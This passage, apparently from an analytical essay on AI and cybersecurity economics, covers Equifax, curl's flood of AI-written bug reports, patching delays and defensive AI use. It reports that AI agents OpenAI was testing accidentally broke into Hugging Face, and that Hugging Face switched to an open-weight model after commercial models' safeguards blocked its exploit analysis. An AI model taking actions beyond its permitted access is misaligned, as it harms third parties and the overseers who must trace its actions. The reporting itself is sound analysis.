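The formula also assumes that layers fail independently and that the organisation has them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies are nothing like this, and describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many of these businesses are presumably tiny. They may also have judged correctly that nobody would bother to attack them. Herley's models predict this as long as attacks are expensive.

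Large companies can have the same weaknesses. On 6 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, free software that the American credit agency Equifax used for its web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government warned Equifax, whose staff updated its systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, Equifax had audited its updating process and listed problems to fix, including that it had no accurate inventory of its own systems.

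Equifax had a security team, regular audits and a policy on updates, but the policy depended on employees remembering what software ran where. A single lapse of this kind can defeat many layers at once. Suppose a company has ten layers like those in the table, but one attempt in 100 bypasses them all, for example through a forgotten server or an administrator's password. Over 100 attempts, the chance of a break-in is 64%, while Lohn's formula would give 2%. Adding 17 more layers lowers it only to 63%, so the company would do better to look for ways around its layers, such as the forgotten server.

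Murphy and Stone argue from past cases and do not measure how often AI-assisted attackers break into such firms. In one of those cases, the 2017 WannaCry worm locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft had released an update that would have protected them. Victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, while economic losses came to more than $4 billion. That is about $16,000 of damage for every dollar the attackers received, compared with about $100 for spam in Rao and Reiley's estimate.

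### When checking falls behind

Adding layers doesn't help when a person has to look at every item that arrives. For example, a team that spends 20 hours a week checking reports of security flaws, at two hours per report, can handle ten a week. If 11 arrive every week, the backlog grows by one report a week. After a year, 52 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks for its turn.

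The eleventh report each week takes the sender no more effort than the tenth, but it affects the team very differently. Up to ten a week, more reports only make the team busier, which is a change in degree. Above ten, people with urgent problems wait longer every week. Even a team with a little spare time can fall badly behind after one burst. At nine reports a week, the team has two spare hours, so it would need 18 weeks to clear an extra 18 reports.

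The share of reports that are genuine can also fall, even if the number of reports doesn't rise. If one report in five is genuine, the team spends an average of ten hours checking reports to find one real problem. If only one in 50 is genuine, it spends 100 hours, or five weeks of its time. A sender can use a chatbot to write a plausible false report in a minute, and the team can then spend two hours checking it. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had the same problem in February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting stories because people were sending it hundreds written by AI.

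A higher share of genuine reports doesn't always solve the problem, because a genuine report takes more work than a false one. Somebody has to repair the flaw and explain it to users. If that takes another eight hours, the team can handle about nine reports a week when 2% are genuine, but only about six when 15% are.

### Floods of bug reports

The best record of a team passing this threshold comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that a small group of developers maintains. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes an unusual amount about his workload. Most of the people who send curl security reports are not attackers. They want to help, to build a reputation or, until recently, to earn the "bug bounty", or reward, that curl paid for genuine flaws.

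During 2025, curl received growing numbers of false security reports written by chatbots. In one week that December, 12 reports came in through HackerOne, a website that handles bug bounties, and the team confirmed none of them. Good reports were also streaming in by email that week, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* wrote that he felt he had done nothing but deal with security reports. Asking reporters to declare their use of AI hadn't worked, because they soon stopped admitting to it, and banned reporters could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

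From March, false reports to curl largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and another large share described ordinary bugs that also needed fixing. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. On one day that month it received 18, as many as it used to get in two months (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

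For each report, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg works about 50 hours a week on curl, so if he handled seven reports a week alone and did nothing else, he would have about seven hours for each.

Either better models or the end of curl's payments could explain why the false reports disappeared. Meanwhile, Bugcrowd, which runs paid bug bounties for companies such as OpenAI and T-Mobile, received more than four times its usual number of submissions over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. This suggests that the reward mattered, since without it people had less reason to send curl reports they hadn't checked.

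The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg described the relief as almost immediate, and the developers went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He knew of no attack resulting from the break, but said it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to post all but the most serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives criminals a little more time to use a flaw before users can install the fix, but Stenberg accepted this because he saw no other way to cope.

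Developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and about two dozen other programs told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, although those who answered were presumably the ones with something to report. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012, stopped taking submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of its money had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them, a balance HackerOne thought had to change. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the programming project had relied on the fund and had no budget of its own, so it stopped paying rewards too, though its volunteers still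 check the reports.

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, writes in *Security Stagflation* that programmes close when the demand for checking exceeds what they can afford to supply.

Rich companies can afford much more. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000, though Microsoft had also widened the range of flaws it pays for. Apple limited how many reports each person could submit. Google lowered some rewards but expected to pay more in total than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

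### Installing the fixes

After developers fix a flaw, everyone who runs the software still has to install the fix. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organisations took to do this rose in a year from 32 days to 43. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of those, and had nearly 50% more of them to fix than a year earlier.

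Figures from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, suggest why. Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each listed flaw on each machine as one "instance". The number of instances rose 78% in a year, from about 296 million to 527 million. The share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%, so the number still open at that point more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million.

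Abbasi adds that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days and that organisations closed more flaws than in any previous year. He concludes that they were working as fast as before but had been given too much to do. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has updated the last machine, while the nine-day figure covers only completed repairs on single machines.

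Qualys and Tenable both sell products for managing software flaws, and Qualys may also have been scanning more machines. The data are from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how the newest flaw-finding models have affected the workload. But they suggest that many organisations had no spare capacity when the models arrived.

Delays in installing fixes also matter more if attackers get faster. Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to start using a known flaw from months to hours. Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, the company is exposed for 13 days. If they need one day, the same company is exposed for 42 days, more than three times as long.

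Defenders can respond by installing fixes faster, but companies move slowly for fear of breaking something. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike went out to customers around the world at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This routine update did more visible damage than most attacks. A company that skips its tests to close a flaw in one day instead of 43 is less exposed to attack but more likely to cause an outage. If it has to install twice as many updates with the same staff, it will have less time to test each one.

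### Finding out what happened

After a break-in, the victim has to work out what the intruder touched, usually by reading logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them. An AI agent makes this harder because it can try thousands of things, most of which fail, and each failure leaves a trace that somebody has to rule out.

In the best-documented example, which was an accident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted this in July 2026. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then used 3 million GPU hours on its investigation, in which its models searched more than 7 billion logs. (A GPU hour is one hour's work by one of the chips that run AI.) Three specialists told Forlini that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and most likely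 about $7 million.

The search cost about a tenth of a cent per log, which is very cheap, but the total was high because OpenAI had so many logs to search. A person who spent one second on each log would need almost a thousand years of full-time work, so nobody could have done the search without AI.

OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the chips from its own research. But that would have delayed the research, and an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The estimate is based on what computing costs OpenAI, and an outside customer would have paid much more for the same work.

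*Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, compares this $7 million with the $20,000 that Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD for flaws, a ratio of 350 to 1. The comparison doesn't work because the figures come from unrelated events. Nobody investigated an attack on OpenBSD, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't use Anthropic's search. OpenAI was also checking its own systems for anything else its agents had done, a much bigger job than most victims face.

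The victim's side of the case is more relevant to ordinary companies. According to lucavauda, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which led nowhere. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. Hugging Face's AI-based security system did connect the signals, but it underrated the alert's severity and so never woke the staff on call. In Lohn's terms, the company had detected the attacker and gained little from it. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for $100 million. That figure is a compensation claim, so it doesn't show what the investigation and repairs cost.

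### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws and fix them before an attacker does. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that more effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, because a program has a limited number of flaws and an attacker can use only those the defender has missed.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search it equally well but independently. If each finds 10% of them, the attacker finds ten and the defender has already fixed one of those, leaving nine he can use. If each finds half, he has 25. If each finds 90%, he has nine again, and at 99% he has about one. So as cheaper searches let both sides find more flaws, the number the attacker can use rises until each side finds half, then falls.

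This works only if defenders search for flaws and fix what they find. They also keep adding new flaws as they change the program, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

Curl again provides some of the best evidence of how well AI does defenders' work. Anthropic runs a free service, OSS Scanner, that searches important open-source software for flaws. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using it reported one of the worst flaws found in curl for a long time. A malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, although Stenberg thought a real attack would rarely succeed. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks ahead of schedule. Finding this flaw was worth a good deal of inconvenience, so curl can't simply ignore AI-generated reports.

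On 5 November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding came with a recommended change that would have created the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, so the scanner was good at finding faults, though bad at identifying which ones mattered. At two hours each, checking all 45 would have taken the team in the earlier example four and a half weeks. Some findings came with a fix that needed almost no changes, but more often a person had to write one. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the bugs were still waiting, and his team hadn't yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs from the same email. He said the project might leave the scheme if the findings stayed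 so trivial.

AI has made one part of checking reports easier. A good report contains a "reproducer", a short program that triggers the flaw, which developers can run to confirm it. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, and Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Google says it prefers concise reports that contain little besides the reproducer.

A reproducer works rather like the computing puzzles that Dwork and Naor proposed for email, except that even a million stolen computers can't make one for a flaw that doesn't exist. But a reproducer shows only that something goes wrong. Stenberg complains that models combine curl's options in ways nobody would ever use and then report the result as a vulnerability. An experienced person still has to spend time deciding whether a real user could be harmed.

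AI may also reduce the time that security staff waste on false alarms. Carlini and colleagues searched Enron's emails for stray passwords, as a company could search its own files. The conventional tool raised about 130 false alarms, and the language model, which cost more to run, raised about 30. If an employee on the average US wage takes five minutes to dismiss each one, the false alarms cost about $370 in staff time with the conventional tool and about $90 with the model. Even including computing costs, the model is cheaper and finds more passwords. This calculation uses one old set of emails, and a real company would have to keep paying to search new ones, much as it does for its spam filter.

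Defenders can run into obstacles that attackers avoid. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards treated analyzing an exploit much like trying to use one, according to lucavauda. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and found about four times as many stolen secrets as on its first pass. The lack of outside control that worries Bengio and colleagues made this model useful to Hugging Face.

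The gains from using AI for defence go mainly to organisations with staff who can act on what it finds. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to catch a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version reached the public. Some of this protection reaches people who do nothing themselves, such as owners of phones whose makers fix them remotely. It does less for companies that run their own ageing software and have nobody to read the alerts. These companies are also the most likely to become worth attacking as attacks get cheaper.

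Hiring more developers could make up some of the missing time. Stenberg wants the companies that use curl in their products to fund this by paying for support contracts. He promised to keep helping paying customers during the July break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.
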